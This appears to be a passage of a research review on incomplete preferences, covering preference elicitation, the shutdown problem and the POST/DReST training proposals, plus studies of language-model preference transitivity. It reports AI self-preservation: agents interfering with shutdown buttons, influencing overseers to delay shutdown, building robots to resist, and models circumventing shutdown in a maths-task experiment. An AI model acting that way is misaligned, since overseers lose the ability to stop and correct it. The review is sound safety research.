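A system can ask a person to reject the options they wouldn't choose and keep the rest, instead of asking for a single winner. This gives a learner more information. A single pick shows only that the person doesn't prefer any other option on the menu to the one they picked. If they keep *a* and *b* and reject *c*, this also shows that *c* is worse than something they kept.

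Benavoli and colleagues show how to learn several utility functions from choices in which a person may keep more than one option. With two options and two functions, the person keeps both options if each is better under one function, and keeps only one if it is better under both. In their simulation, one option had utilities of 9.47 and 3.05. The simulated person rejected an alternative with utilities of 7.25 and 1.79, which was worse under both functions, but kept one with 9.10 and 8.88, which was better under the second.

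The learner recovered the two utility functions from 100 choices among 60 options well enough to reproduce the choices, but it did not recover the functions' exact values. The test was favourable because the simulated person had two utility functions and the learner was given that number. With real people, a designer would have to estimate how many functions to use, and each additional function requires more data.

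### Asserting only what the answers imply

A system can also leave two options unranked when a person's answers don't show which one they prefer. Salvatore Greco, Vincent Mousseau and Roman Słowiński developed one such method, robust ordinal regression, in 2008. It starts with a class of models that might describe the person's preferences and removes any that contradict their answers. It then reports that the person prefers one option to another only if all the remaining models agree.

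Cailloux and Destercke give an example with three criteria, which could be the comfort, speed and cheapness of a trip. The system's only information is that the traveller prefers (0, 0, 2) to (0, 4, 0), so she would give up 4 points of speed for 2 points of cheapness when comfort is 0. The system also assumes preferential independence, which means that if two trips score the same on some criterion, changing that shared score does not affect which trip she prefers.

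The answer implies that she prefers (3, 0, 2) to (3, 4, 0), because both trips now score 3 for comfort instead of 0 and their scores for speed and cheapness are unchanged.

The traveller's original answer doesn't settle whether she prefers (1, 1, 1) or (0, 2, 2). Suppose she adds up her scores with weights of 1, 1 and 3. The trips in her original answer are then worth 6 and 4, which matches that answer, while (1, 1, 1) is worth 5 and (0, 2, 2) is worth 8. With weights of 10, 1 and 3, her original answer still holds, but (1, 1, 1) is worth 14 and (0, 2, 2) still 8. Both sets of weights fit everything she has said, so the system leaves the pair unranked.

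The conclusions are only as reliable as the assumptions that define the class of models. If the system assumed equal weights for comfort and speed, it would rank (0, 2, 2) first, which might be wrong. The assumption of preferential independence can also fail, as it does for the diner whose preference between soups depends on the main course.

In its basic form, the method treats every unranked pair as a gap in the system's knowledge, not in the person's preferences. Designers can include models in which the person leaves some pairs unranked, so that the system can also conclude that the person has no preference.

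Wang suggests a similar design that treats disagreement between reward models as a sign of a hard choice. An agent would contain several reward models, each weighting the objectives in a slightly different but reasonable way, and would have a preference only when all of them agreed. Wang has not tested the idea. Reward models may also disagree because they have too little data, so a designer would need other evidence that the person cannot rank the options.

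### Asking, showing or deciding

A question is useful when the system doesn't know the answer and the answer could change what it does. In the example, if the traveller adds up weighted scores, (1, 1, 1) is better exactly when a point of comfort is worth more to her than a point of speed and a point of cheapness combined. One question would settle that. But if a trip scoring (3, 2, 2) is also available, the system has no reason to ask, because that trip is at least as good as the other two on every criterion.

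If a traveller can't say which of two trips she prefers, and still can't after one is slightly improved, more questions about that pair are unlikely to reveal a preference. The system should then show her both trips or choose one itself.

In *On the hierarchical nature of partial preferences over lotteries*, Sauro (2017) argues for showing people several options. In the paper's example, Alice wants a phone and can rank operating systems, brands and colours separately. She prefers a phone with her favourite system and third-choice brand to one that is her second choice on both. But she also prefers a phone with her favourite brand and second-choice system to one with her favourite system and second-choice brand, so neither feature has strict priority. Stating a complete ranking would take her about as long as comparing all the phones herself. Sauro proposes a program that uses the preferences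 she can state to remove most of the phones, then lets her choose from a short list. When choosing, she can also consider things she never thought to tell the program.

To serve these users, a language model must recognise when their stated preferences leave a question open. The four models that Hosseini and colleagues tested were much less accurate on questions with no determinate answer than on matching questions that had one, and in several settings their accuracy on the indeterminate questions fell almost to zero. Accuracy barely changed when the researchers also accepted answers that stated an assumption. When they let models report that a harder allocation problem had no solution, the models detected more of the impossible cases but also wrongly rejected solvable ones. An ordinary program can make these checks reliably, so the language model only has to ask the user about what is left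 open.

A system can also ask too many questions. Benavoli and colleagues describe a strategy they call "corporate", in which the robot proposes whatever the person is most likely to accept. The person may accept even a tiny improvement, so it can take many rounds to reach the best option. A company that charges for each use would profit from the extra rounds.

### Who should settle a hard choice?

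Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to making human preferences the target of alignment. As Wang reports, they would instead align a system with norms suited to its role. A travel assistant, for example, might follow the norms of a good travel agent. Wang replies that these norms can conflict and produce hard choices of their own. Wang also argues that choice data are plentiful, while other approaches tend to rely on experts and so are less democratic. Norms can indeed conflict, but they can still help with gaps in a person's preferences in a way that a score can't. A good travel agent can explain to a hesitant client how two trips differ and wait for a decision, without having to rank them.

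Ruth Chang, who argues that some options are on a par, wants machines to leave hard choices to people, partly because of what people gain by deliberating. If Sartre's student thinks about whether to leave his mother and decides to go, he forms a new preference and, in doing so, shapes what kind of person he is. A coin toss would settle the choice without changing him in this way.

Wang agrees about the value of deliberation but thinks that machines can't hand every hard choice back to people. A self-driving car may face many of them, because it must balance risks to different people at every moment. Returning each one to the driver would defeat the car's purpose and could cause crashes. Wang thinks the same is probably true of automated trading and some uses in healthcare and war. Picking arbitrarily is fine for choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but less suitable when lives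 are at stake. A machine could also resolve hard choices by revising its own objectives, as people do, but Wang warns that its objectives might then drift away from human ones.

People can instead decide the trade-offs in advance. Wang describes how Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers. Sending organs farther gives the sickest patients more equal access, but longer journeys carry medical risks. The researchers identified the policies that no other policy beat on every measure, and left the choice among them to policymakers. Once they choose one, a program can rank patients as soon as a liver becomes available.

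Such a policy still completes the ranking. One candidate subtracts a fixed distance penalty from each patient's medical urgency, so it compares any two patients, including pairs that doctors might be unable to rank. A self-driving car also uses fixed weights, but engineers usually tune them until the car performs well in test scenarios. Wang notes that nobody claims the results are a defensible ethical judgement about who should bear the risk. Neither system can stop to ask about each case, but the liver policymakers can see what they are giving up before they choose a policy.

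## Training agents to have no preference about when they are shut down

AI systems have to work around gaps in people's preferences, but designers can also deliberately put gaps in a system's own preferences. The best-developed proposal for doing this aims to keep AI agents from resisting shutdown.

### Why a useful agent cares about its off switch

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. This is hard. An agent that earns money for its user, for example, will usually earn more if it keeps running, so it has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the button. If it expects to lose money by continuing to run, it has a reason to press the button itself.

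Thornley turns this into theorems. In the first, an agent can leave its shutdown button alone or make a press more or less likely. It will reliably make a press less likely if it prefers what it expects to get with the button unpressed, and more likely if it prefers what it expects to get after a press.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists six assumptions behind this result, and completeness is not one of them. The agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available. It prefers a higher chance of a better outcome, and it doesn't mind moving probability between outcomes it regards as equal. It plans by backward induction, and it doesn't care for its own sake whether it has interfered with the shutdown button.

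The next step uses completeness to show that a useful agent will nearly always prefer either the shorter or the longer run. Suppose an agent strictly ranks 100 short runs and, separately, 100 long ones. If its preferences are complete and transitive, each short run can tie with at most one long run, because two long runs that tied with it would also have to tie with each other. At most 100 of the 10,000 pairs of a short run and a long run are therefore ties. In the remaining pairs, at least 99 per cent of the total, the agent prefers one run and so has a reason to interfere with the button.

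Thornley also shows that the more patient an agent is, meaning the more it cares about later rewards, the more it will give up to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed.

### Preferences only between runs of the same length

An agent with incomplete preferences can lack a preference between a short run and a long one without ranking them exactly equal. Thornley uses this idea in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, which proposes training agents to satisfy Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is one possible run of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. A POST-agent has preferences between many pairs of same-length runs, but none between runs of different lengths.

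By Thornley's behavioural definition, an agent has no preference between two runs if it chooses between them at random, even at odds of 70 to 30. Suppose an agent always takes $100 over $1 when both runs are long. It chooses at random between a short run that earns $1 and a long run that earns $1, and it still does so when the long run earns $100. This agent has a preferential gap between the short run and the long ones. Under POST the gap is global, meaning that no improvement to either run would make the agent prefer it.

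POST doesn't specify what the agent should want from a run of a given length. Thornley argues that it would keep even his standard bad case, an agent that cares only about making paperclips, from resisting shutdown. He expects POST to be easier to train than an aversion to resisting shutdown, because what counts as resisting depends on human judgement. For example, a trainer would have to distinguish an agent that stays on by manipulating its user, which counts as resisting, from one that stays on by satisfying its user. Measuring the length of a run doesn't require that judgement. To keep the agent from completing its preferences later, Thornley relies on resolute choice.

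### From POST to ignoring the odds of shutdown

Thornley argues that a POST-agent need not choose at random whether to resist shutdown, even though resisting tends to lead to a longer run. A capable agent in the outside world never chooses between fixed run lengths, only between lotteries over them. For example, a late shutdown might be 99 per cent likely if the agent resists and 1 per cent likely if it allows shutdown, but early and late shutdowns are possible either way. An agent that gave some length a probability of zero could never revise that estimate in response to new evidence, so it would not be competent.

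Thornley then derives how a POST-agent will choose between such lotteries:

1. The agent has no preference between two lotteries unless they give some chance to exactly the same run lengths. This follows from POST if the agent has no preference cycles, satisfies Lederman's axiom of negative dominance (a preferred gamble must offer some preferred prize), and meets a technical condition against arbitrary exceptions.
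2. An agent with no preference among several outcomes will not pay to change their odds. If a wheel decides which free ice cream you get, and you have no preference among the flavours on it, you won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel.
3. The agent therefore won't pay to make one run length more likely than another. If option X is at least as good as Y for every run length, and better for at least one, the agent chooses X, however the options affect the odds of each length. Thornley calls this Neutrality.
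4. Resisting shutdown almost always uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goals. When it does, some way of allowing shutdown is better for at least one run length and no worse for the others, so the agent doesn't resist.

Neutrality leaves some ordinary choices open. Suppose an agent can earn $1 now, or invest and earn $3 later if it is still running. Taking the dollar is better if the run is short, and investing is better if it is long. Thornley proves a stronger result, Neutrality+, that settles such cases. It needs the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for runs of any one length, full transitivity, and a weak form of independence. The agent then chooses X over Y whenever

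Σₗ uₗ(X) > Σₗ uₗ(Y),

where uₗ(X) is the expected utility of X given that the run has length l. Taking the dollar is worth 1 for either length, or 2 in total. Investing is worth 0 and 3, or 3 in total, so the agent invests.

An expected-utility maximiser would multiply each uₗ(X) by the probability of length l given X. Suppose X leaves the button alone, while Y pays to delay shutdown:

| | Utility if the run is short | Utility if the run is long | Chance of a short run | Expected utility | Sum used in Neutrality+ |
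|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 8 | 90% | 5.3 | 13 |
| Y | 4 | 8 | 10% | 7.6 | 12 |

The expected-utility maximiser takes Y, because Y makes the higher-scoring long run much more likely. The neutral agent takes X, because choosing the delay loses a point in a short run and gains nothing in a long one.

Adding up utilities from runs of different lengths requires a common scale, and a POST-agent never directly compares a short run with a long one. Thornley gets the scale from the agent's preferences between gambles. One gamble gives an even chance of a good short run or a bad long run. The other gives an even chance of a bad short run or a good long run. If the agent is indifferent between them, the difference between good and bad counts equally at both lengths. A designer can train the agent to have a different scale. If each dollar in a long run counts nine times as much as a dollar in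 a short one, the agent acts as though a long run had a 90 per cent chance of happening, but it still acts as though its choices can't change that chance.

Under Neutrality+, the agent can rank any two lotteries with the same finite set of possible run lengths. According to Thornley, the agent will face only choices between such lotteries once deployed, so the gaps in its preferences appear only in training, where it chooses between runs of fixed but different lengths.

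### When a neutral agent would still resist

A neutral agent could block its shutdown button by accident. If the best site for a paperclip factory is on top of the button, the agent will build there. Thornley suggests putting several buttons in different places, so that the agent is very unlikely to cover them all by chance.

A harder case arises when the agent treats its own survival as evidence of its power. Suppose that allowing shutdown yields 1 paperclip if the run is short and 3 if it is long. Resisting yields none if the run is short but 10 if it is long, because an agent that resisted and survived would conclude that it was powerful enough to make more. If both lengths count equally, Neutrality+ favours resisting, which totals 10 paperclips against 4 for allowing shutdown.

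Thornley replies that surviving after hardly trying would be even stronger evidence of power. The agent would then prefer a token effort, worth 0 and 11, which in his example raises the chance of a long run only from 10 to 10.01 per cent. This is reassuring only where token efforts fail, because an agent that could disable its button with a single command would not need to try harder.

A commenter on an earlier forum post by Thornley, also called *The shutdown problem*, raised a related worry. To evaluate a very bad action, a neutral agent has to consider what would happen if people saw the action and left the agent running anyway. Reasoning from such implausible assumptions can lead to strange conclusions, and it may be hard to build agents that do it well.

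A neutral agent may also arrange in advance to resist shutdown. Suppose a money-making agent faces a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the agent can earn an extra $3 at the end of a long run, but its overseers will probably shut it down first. If it lands tails, the run will be long anyway and there is no extra money to earn. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist the agent's shutdown if the coin lands heads, which raises the chance of a long run after heads from 20 to 80 per cent.

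The robot raises the average earnings of a long run from $2.50 to $3.33 without changing what any particular run earns. A long run earns $2 after tails and $5 after heads, and the robot makes more of the long runs follow heads. A short run earns $2 either way, so the neutral agent builds the robot. If the robot costs $1, the averages for long and short runs add up to $4.50 without it and $3.33 with it, so the agent doesn't build it. Thornley expects such arrangements to cost enough in practice that agents will rarely make them.

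The agent would not give anything up to resist once the coin had landed, so its preferences before and after the toss conflict. This violates independence, which fits Lederman's finding that agents with certain kinds of gaps in their preferences can't satisfy both independence and negative dominance. Thornley accepts that a money pump could exploit this, and that the agent might change its own preferences to avoid it. He expects such changes to be difficult, expensive and usually visible to people, who could then shut the agent down.

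### A reward for varying the length of runs

Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to produce agents that always choose the same run length, usually the one with the highest reward. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) counters this with a reward function called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), which gives agents less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length.

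The agent collects coins in a gridworld, a small grid of squares with walls, and can step on a button that delays shutdown. It plays the same gridworld many times in a row without remembering earlier plays. In play number i, the reward for collecting a coin of value c is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier plays with the length the agent has now chosen, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in a play of the chosen length.

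Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the short run in its first two plays. In the third play, (i − 1)/k equals 1, and the agent collects everything available. If it chooses the short run again, a is 2, so it earns 0.9¹, or 0.90. If it chooses the long run, a is 0, so it earns 0.9⁻¹, or 1.11.

Dividing by m removes the usual incentive to choose long runs. If the best coin is worth 2 in a short run and 4 in a long run, the agent earns the same reward for collecting either, apart from the adjustment for repetition. But if it takes the long run and collects only a coin worth 2, it earns half as much.

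An agent that remembered its earlier plays could alternate between short and long runs, but without memory the best it can do is choose at random. Over 32 plays, an agent that always chooses the same length earns at most 15.9, while one that tosses a fair coin each time and collects everything available earns 32.7 on average. Thornley and colleagues proved in an earlier paper that any policy that maximises this reward chooses every length with the same probability and collects as much as possible at each.

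### Gridworlds and a small language model

Cullen and colleagues measured neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of run length. With two lengths, an even split scores 1, a 90 to 10 split scores 0.47, and always choosing the same length scores 0. Usefulness is the share of coins the agent collects out of those available for the run length it chose. The baseline agents received an ordinary reward equal to the value of each coin. All the scores below come from gridworlds or prompts that the agents had not seen in training.

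| Agent | Reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld agent (PPO) | Ordinary | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| Gridworld agent (PPO) | DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| Gridworld agent (A2C) | Ordinary | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| Gridworld agent (A2C) | DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ordinary | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | DReST | 1.000 | 0.966 |

PPO and A2C are standard reinforcement learning algorithms, and Llama-3.2-3B is a small language model. The DReST gridworld agents did better than the baselines on new gridworlds, which surprised Cullen and colleagues. On the training gridworlds, however, PPO agents scored lower with DReST (0.886) than with the ordinary reward (0.947). The researchers suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from memorising the training gridworlds.

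These tests were very small. No gridworld was larger than five squares by five. The researchers made the 976 training gridworlds by rotating, reflecting and shifting 34 designs, and they trained the agents on laptops. The language model worked from a written description instead of moving through a gridworld. It picked one of five options, such as pressing the button and collecting the more valuable coin. The 1,000 test prompts differed from the 400 training prompts mainly in the values of the coins and the order of the options.

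In one set of 1,000 answers, the language model trained with DReST chose the best long run 436 times and the best short run 564 times, while the baseline always chose the best long run. The DReST model sometimes justified the short run by saying that pressing the button had no advantage, and the long run by pointing to the more valuable coin. Someone who read only these explanations would think it had a reason for each choice.

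### Does random choice carry over to oversight?

Cullen and colleagues also gave the language models 100 prompts in which they could influence a human overseer to delay shutdown. In the published example, a model that leaves the overseer alone has a 90 per cent chance of early shutdown. It collects 21 coins if shutdown comes early and 46 if it comes late. If the model influences the overseer, the chance of early shutdown falls to 25 per cent, but it collects only 8 coins if shutdown comes early and 30 if it comes late. The expected total is slightly higher if the model influences the overseer (24.5 coins) than if it doesn't (23.5).

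The baseline model chose to influence the overseer 91 per cent of the time, and the DReST model 47 per cent. In theory, a neutral agent would never do so, because leaving the overseer alone yields more coins for both run lengths. A rate of 47 per cent in 100 prompts is about what choosing at random would produce. The DReST model may have learned to randomise when a prompt offers an early and a late shutdown, even where a neutral agent would have a firm preference.

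The result therefore supports the claim that DReST can remove a preference for longer runs, but not yet the claim that POST leads to Neutrality+. Cullen and colleagues leave a direct test of Neutrality+ to future work and plan to try DReST on agents that use computers and browse the web. Shutdown tests built from realistic tasks would help, and *ShutdownMod* (2026) presents a way to turn any trajectory into a shutdown evaluation.

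### What a neutral agent gives up

Thorstad objects that neutral agents pass up the benefits of running longer. In a gridworld with a coin worth 2 in a short run and another worth 4 in a long run, an ordinary agent collects 4, while a perfectly neutral one collects 3 on average. If the second coin is worth 100, the neutral agent collects 51 on average, 49 less than the ordinary agent. This gap grows without limit as the second coin's value rises, although with two equally likely lengths it can't exceed half of what the ordinary agent collects. The neutral agent still scores 1 for usefulness, because that measure is conditional on the length of the run.

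Cullen and colleagues chose this measure knowing that it departs from the ordinary meaning of usefulness. An agent that maximised total coins would have to prefer the longer run, which is the preference they are trying to remove. Thornley replies that the agent chooses randomly between run lengths only in training. In use, an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ works and invests as it would if it had no influence over when it shuts down, and its user can still decide to let it run longer. It would also still protect itself from damage. For example, a robot that collects rubbish would wait for a gap in the traffic, because a collision would reduce what it achieves without changing when the shutdown signal comes.

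This reply answers the gridworld example but not the whole objection. In a case Thornley describes, an agent can earn its user $1 by legal work or $2 by theft. If it keeps running, it will earn another $100 either way, but theft makes an early shutdown 99 per cent likely, compared with 1 per cent for legal work. The neutral agent steals, because theft earns a dollar more whether or not the agent is shut down early. The user can expect about $100 from legal work and $3 from theft.

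Thorstad compares such reasoning to an argument for not paying taxes. Whether or not you go to jail, you will have more money if you don't pay, but not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley answers a similar case from the philosopher James M. Joyce, in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect your car. Whether or not you return to a smashed windscreen, you would rather not have paid, but paying makes a smashed windscreen much less likely. Thornley points out that you prefer paying and having an intact windscreen to not paying and having a smashed one, while a POST-agent has no preference between a long run and a short one. The agent is therefore not inconsistent, but that doesn't help the user, who does prefer the long run.

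Thornley accepts this drawback. Because the agent allows shutdown, people can stop it and retrain it to care about theft as well as money. This works if people notice the damage in time and can reverse it. Nobody yet knows how serious the drawback would be in practice, since Cullen and colleagues have measured usefulness only for runs of a given length.

### Asking an agent to stop

Thorstad also doubts that Thornley's first theorem describes the situation that matters most. The theorem covers an agent's preferences when nobody has asked it to do anything, and a request can change those preferences. A dog that has picked up something disgusting prefers to eat it, but may prefer to drop it once its owner says so. Similarly, an agent that is asked to stop learns that continuing may be harmful, so it may now expect to do better by shutting down. If it also cares about respecting people's wishes,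 it won't be indifferent to interfering with the button after a request, so one of the theorem's assumptions fails.

An experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad discusses, shows how much instructions can affect whether language models resist shutdown. Thirteen models were solving maths problems when they learned that asking for another problem would trigger their shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all since superseded, got around the shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the user told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else. Other researchers eliminated the behaviour in three models by explaining how to comply. But Benavoli and colleagues point out that most models resisted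 more when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing rules, than when it came from the user.

Thorstad criticises the use of the theorem to argue that AI could cause a catastrophe. The objection weakens that argument, which also depends on agents ignoring an emphatic request to stop, but it does less damage to the case for POST as a precaution. Thornley proposes POST for the case in which attempts to make agents care about people's wishes have failed, and a request may then change little. How much performance to give up for this precaution depends on how likely that failure is, which neither the theorem nor the experiments with maths problems can show.

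### Giving the shutdown instruction strict priority

Benavoli and colleagues respond to Thornley's theorems by keeping complete preferences and dropping continuity. In their model, each option combines a task with a decision to stay on or shut down, and a person has told the agent whether they want it on or off. The agent must never block a shutdown the person wants or cause one they don't. How it ranks tasks must not depend on whether it shuts down, and its preference about shutting down must not depend on the task.

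If the agent has a single utility function, the last requirement means that it adds a score for its shutdown decision to a score for the task. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the shutdown score must depend on the person's instruction. For example, the agent could get the same bonus for obeying an instruction to stay on as for obeying one to shut down.

It is hard to choose how large a bonus an agent should get for obeying a shutdown instruction. Suppose the bonus is 10 and no task is worth more than 4. The agent will obey if disobeying lets it finish one more task, but not if disobeying lets it finish three more tasks worth 12 in total. Any finite bonus fails if there are enough tasks. An infinite bonus fails too, because infinity plus 2 equals infinity plus 4, so an obedient agent would value a task worth 2 as much as one worth 4. Benavoli and colleagues therefore use lexicographic preferences,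 where the agent compares options first by whether they obey the shutdown instruction and only then by the value of the task.

They advise building this priority into the agent instead of having the agent learn it from people's choices. If the data don't record what the person had asked for in each case, the agent learns only whether people usually wanted it on or off, and acts on that every time.

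Strict priority avoids the main drawback of POST. An agent told to keep working can value a longer run as much as its user does, because it can compare longer runs with shorter ones. But the model assumes that the agent simply decides whether it stays on. If shutdown is uncertain, strict priority has its usual problem, which is that an agent told to stay on would sacrifice any amount of work to make an accidental shutdown slightly less likely. It might spend its time guarding its power supply. Benavoli and colleagues recognise the general problem, but think that shutdown is easier to handle than a rule such as "do not kill", because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for the consequences, as when a pilot stands ready to take over from an autopilot.

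The model also takes the person's instruction as given, so it does not cover an agent that tries to influence whether the instruction comes, for example by hiding a mistake that would lead its user to switch it off. Benavoli and colleagues note that they have left out time, and that an agent might give something up now to control its button later. Neutrality is meant to prevent this behaviour. The two approaches may be compatible, since a preference relation can have both strict priorities and gaps. An agent could have no preference about when a shutdown instruction comes, but give that instruction priority over everything else once it does.

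## Whether language models' own preferences are complete and transitive

Developers can try to train a preferential gap into a language model, as Cullen and colleagues did with DReST, but the models most people use had no such training. Researchers studying these models usually say that a model prefers x to y if it reliably chooses x over y. By this definition, there is good evidence that capable models' preferences are mostly transitive. There is much less evidence about whether they are complete, because the usual tests force the model to choose.

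### From forced choices to a utility function

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used a method that later studies have adapted or criticised. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two at a time, asked which it would prefer, and accepted only "A" or "B". They asked each question repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders, to estimate how likely the model was to choose each one.

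They then fitted a formula that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x), and its utility varies around that average with variance σ²(x) each time the model chooses. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model chooses the better outcome 84 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues checked how well the fitted utilities predicted the model's choices. They also drew outcomes three at a time and counted how often the choices formed a cycle.

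| Measure | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated choices | How reliably the model picks one option | Whether an even split is indifference, a gap or noise |
| Swapping the order | A habit of picking whichever option comes first | Whether that habit settles a tie or a gap |
| Fitted utilities | How well one ranking predicts the choices | A gap that looks like noise |
| Counting cycles | Intransitive choices | Gaps that the model fills consistently |

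A model's preferences can be incomplete even when fitted utilities match its choices. Suppose a model always chooses a discounted train over a full-price one, but splits evenly between the plane and either train. Thurstone's formula can fit these choices by giving the plane's utility a very large variance. The formula can't fit the choices if the model also always chooses a discounted plane over a full-price one and splits evenly on all four pairings of a train with a plane. The planes' utilities would then have to vary by more than the value of the train discount but less than the value of the plane discount, and the trains' utilities by more than the value of the plane discount but less than the value of the train discount. This is impossible because each discount would have to be worth more than the other.

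Mazeika and colleagues used decisiveness as a proxy for completeness, but a model with incomplete preferences can be perfectly decisive if it follows a fixed rule whenever it has no ranking between two options. A model with complete preferences can also be indecisive if it ranks many options as exactly equal. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses a "completeness index", the probability that the model's answer is one of the options on the menu. This index measures whether the model follows the format rather than whether it has a ranking.

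### A small-improvement test

The small-improvement argument suggests a better test:

1. Find two options, x and y, that the model chooses about equally often in each order.
2. Write a slightly better version of each, x+ and y+. Confirm that the model chooses x+ over x, and y+ over y, about 95 per cent of the time.
3. Ask the model to choose between x+ and y, and between x and y+.
4. If the choices remain evenly split, increase the improvements until they tip.

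If the model is indifferent between x and y, it should now choose x+ over y. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts the same for a model that gives x and y equal scores but chooses with some noise. Such a model should choose x+ over y as often as it chooses x+ over x, or 95 per cent of the time. If the model has a gap between x and y, the split between x+ and y should stay near 50 per cent. A hundred answers are enough to distinguish these results, since the standard error is only about 5 percentage points.

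Noise can still look like a gap if some comparisons are harder than others. x+ is easy to rank above x because they differ in one respect, but comparing either with y may require weighing many things. Letting the model reason for longer should reduce this kind of noise, while a real gap should remain.

The test also works on a model that always picks whichever of x and y is listed first. If the model uses position only to break ties, it should choose x+ over y in both orders, but if it uses position to settle a preferential gap, it should still pick whichever comes first.

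### Utility models and AI judges in 2025

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary models. The fitted utilities predicted choices better as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25 per cent expected if each choice were a coin toss. The larger models also valued lotteries closer to their expected utility. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

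This is strong evidence that one ranking predicts most of these models' choices. It is weaker evidence about choices between closely matched outcomes, because three outcomes drawn at random from such a varied list often differ greatly in value. A fitted function also ranks outcomes that the model may not rank. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to different numbers of lives and calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They note that the model may deny such a preference if asked outright. If GPT-4o had no ranking and an incidental feature of the question determined its choices, the calculation would still produce an exchange rate.

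Close calls are common when a language model judges other models' answers. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare answers to the instructions in AlpacaEval, presenting each pair in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were intransitive for 4 to 8 per cent of instructions, depending on which three models had written the answers. The rate was highest when the three models were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts were intransitive for 21 to 23 per cent of instructions, not much better than chance.

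Much of this intransitivity came from the order of the answers. For more than 96 per cent of instructions, swapping the answers changed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three verdicts. But GPT-4-Turbo gave some intransitive verdicts even when the order made no difference. Xu and colleagues suggest that it applied different criteria to different pairs, as Tversky's participants did.

Averaged over all the instructions, the results showed no cycles among the 20 ranked models, but the win rates still did not fit a single scale. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, GPT-4-Turbo should therefore have beaten Claude 3 Opus at the same rate, but it won 72 per cent of the time.

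Small discrepancies like this matter because benchmarks often rank models by their win rate against one fixed opponent. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as that opponent in turn, only 20 per cent of the models kept the same rank throughout. They also compared every pair of models and used a Bradley–Terry model to turn the results into scores. The resulting ranking agreed better with human votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. After an adjustment for answer length, the rank correlation rose from 95.0 to 96.4 per cent.

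### Stable rankings and their effects on behaviour

A ranking matters more if it affects what a model does when nobody is asking about its preferences. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, studied this in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly et al., 2026; final version August 2026). Five unnamed frontier models chose between 72 possible donation recipients in all 2,556 pairs, five times per pair. Each model also ranked 36 of the recipients in a single list. For every model, this list and the ranking from its pairwise choices had a correlation of 0.91 or 0.92.

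A correlation of 0.92 is high, but with 36 entities it still means that an entity's position typically differs by about four places between the two lists. The pairwise ranking also came from Elo ratings, a chess scoring system that puts everything in one order even if some of the choices form cycles.

The preferences strongly predicted the models' advice. The correlation between a model's preferences and its recommendations was 0.94 to 0.98 when a simulated user asked which of two entities to support, and 0.80 to 0.91 when the user asked how to divide $100,000. All five models also refused more often to give advice about entities they ranked lower.

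The models' preferences had small or absent effects on the quality of their work. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for one of the entities. Two models were slightly more accurate, by less than 1 percentage point, when the money went to an entity they preferred. One showed the opposite pattern and two showed no clear effect. On harder tasks that required tools, preferences made no detectable difference, though these tests were too small to rule out a modest effect.

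The models often declined to choose between two entities, which might be evidence of gaps in their preferences. The researchers repeated a question up to 100 times to get an answer. A model that hasn't ranked the two entities might well decline, so repeating the question could turn a gap into a choice. But the models refused most when they ranked both entities low, so gaps can't be the whole explanation. A useful follow-up would check whether models also refuse more when two entities are close in the ranking, and whether improving one of them changes how often they refuse.

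### One noisy ranking or several

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for patterns that a single ranking can't explain. They gave seven open-weight models four tasks with 50 items each: choosing the funnier joke, choosing whom a runaway car should hit, and comparing city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They varied the wording, the order and the labels of the options.

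Chawla and colleagues tested whether models satisfy a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, a model that chooses x over y 60 per cent of the time and y over z 70 per cent of the time should choose x over z at least 70 per cent of the time. The models violated it more than noise would explain, even with the wording and order held fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

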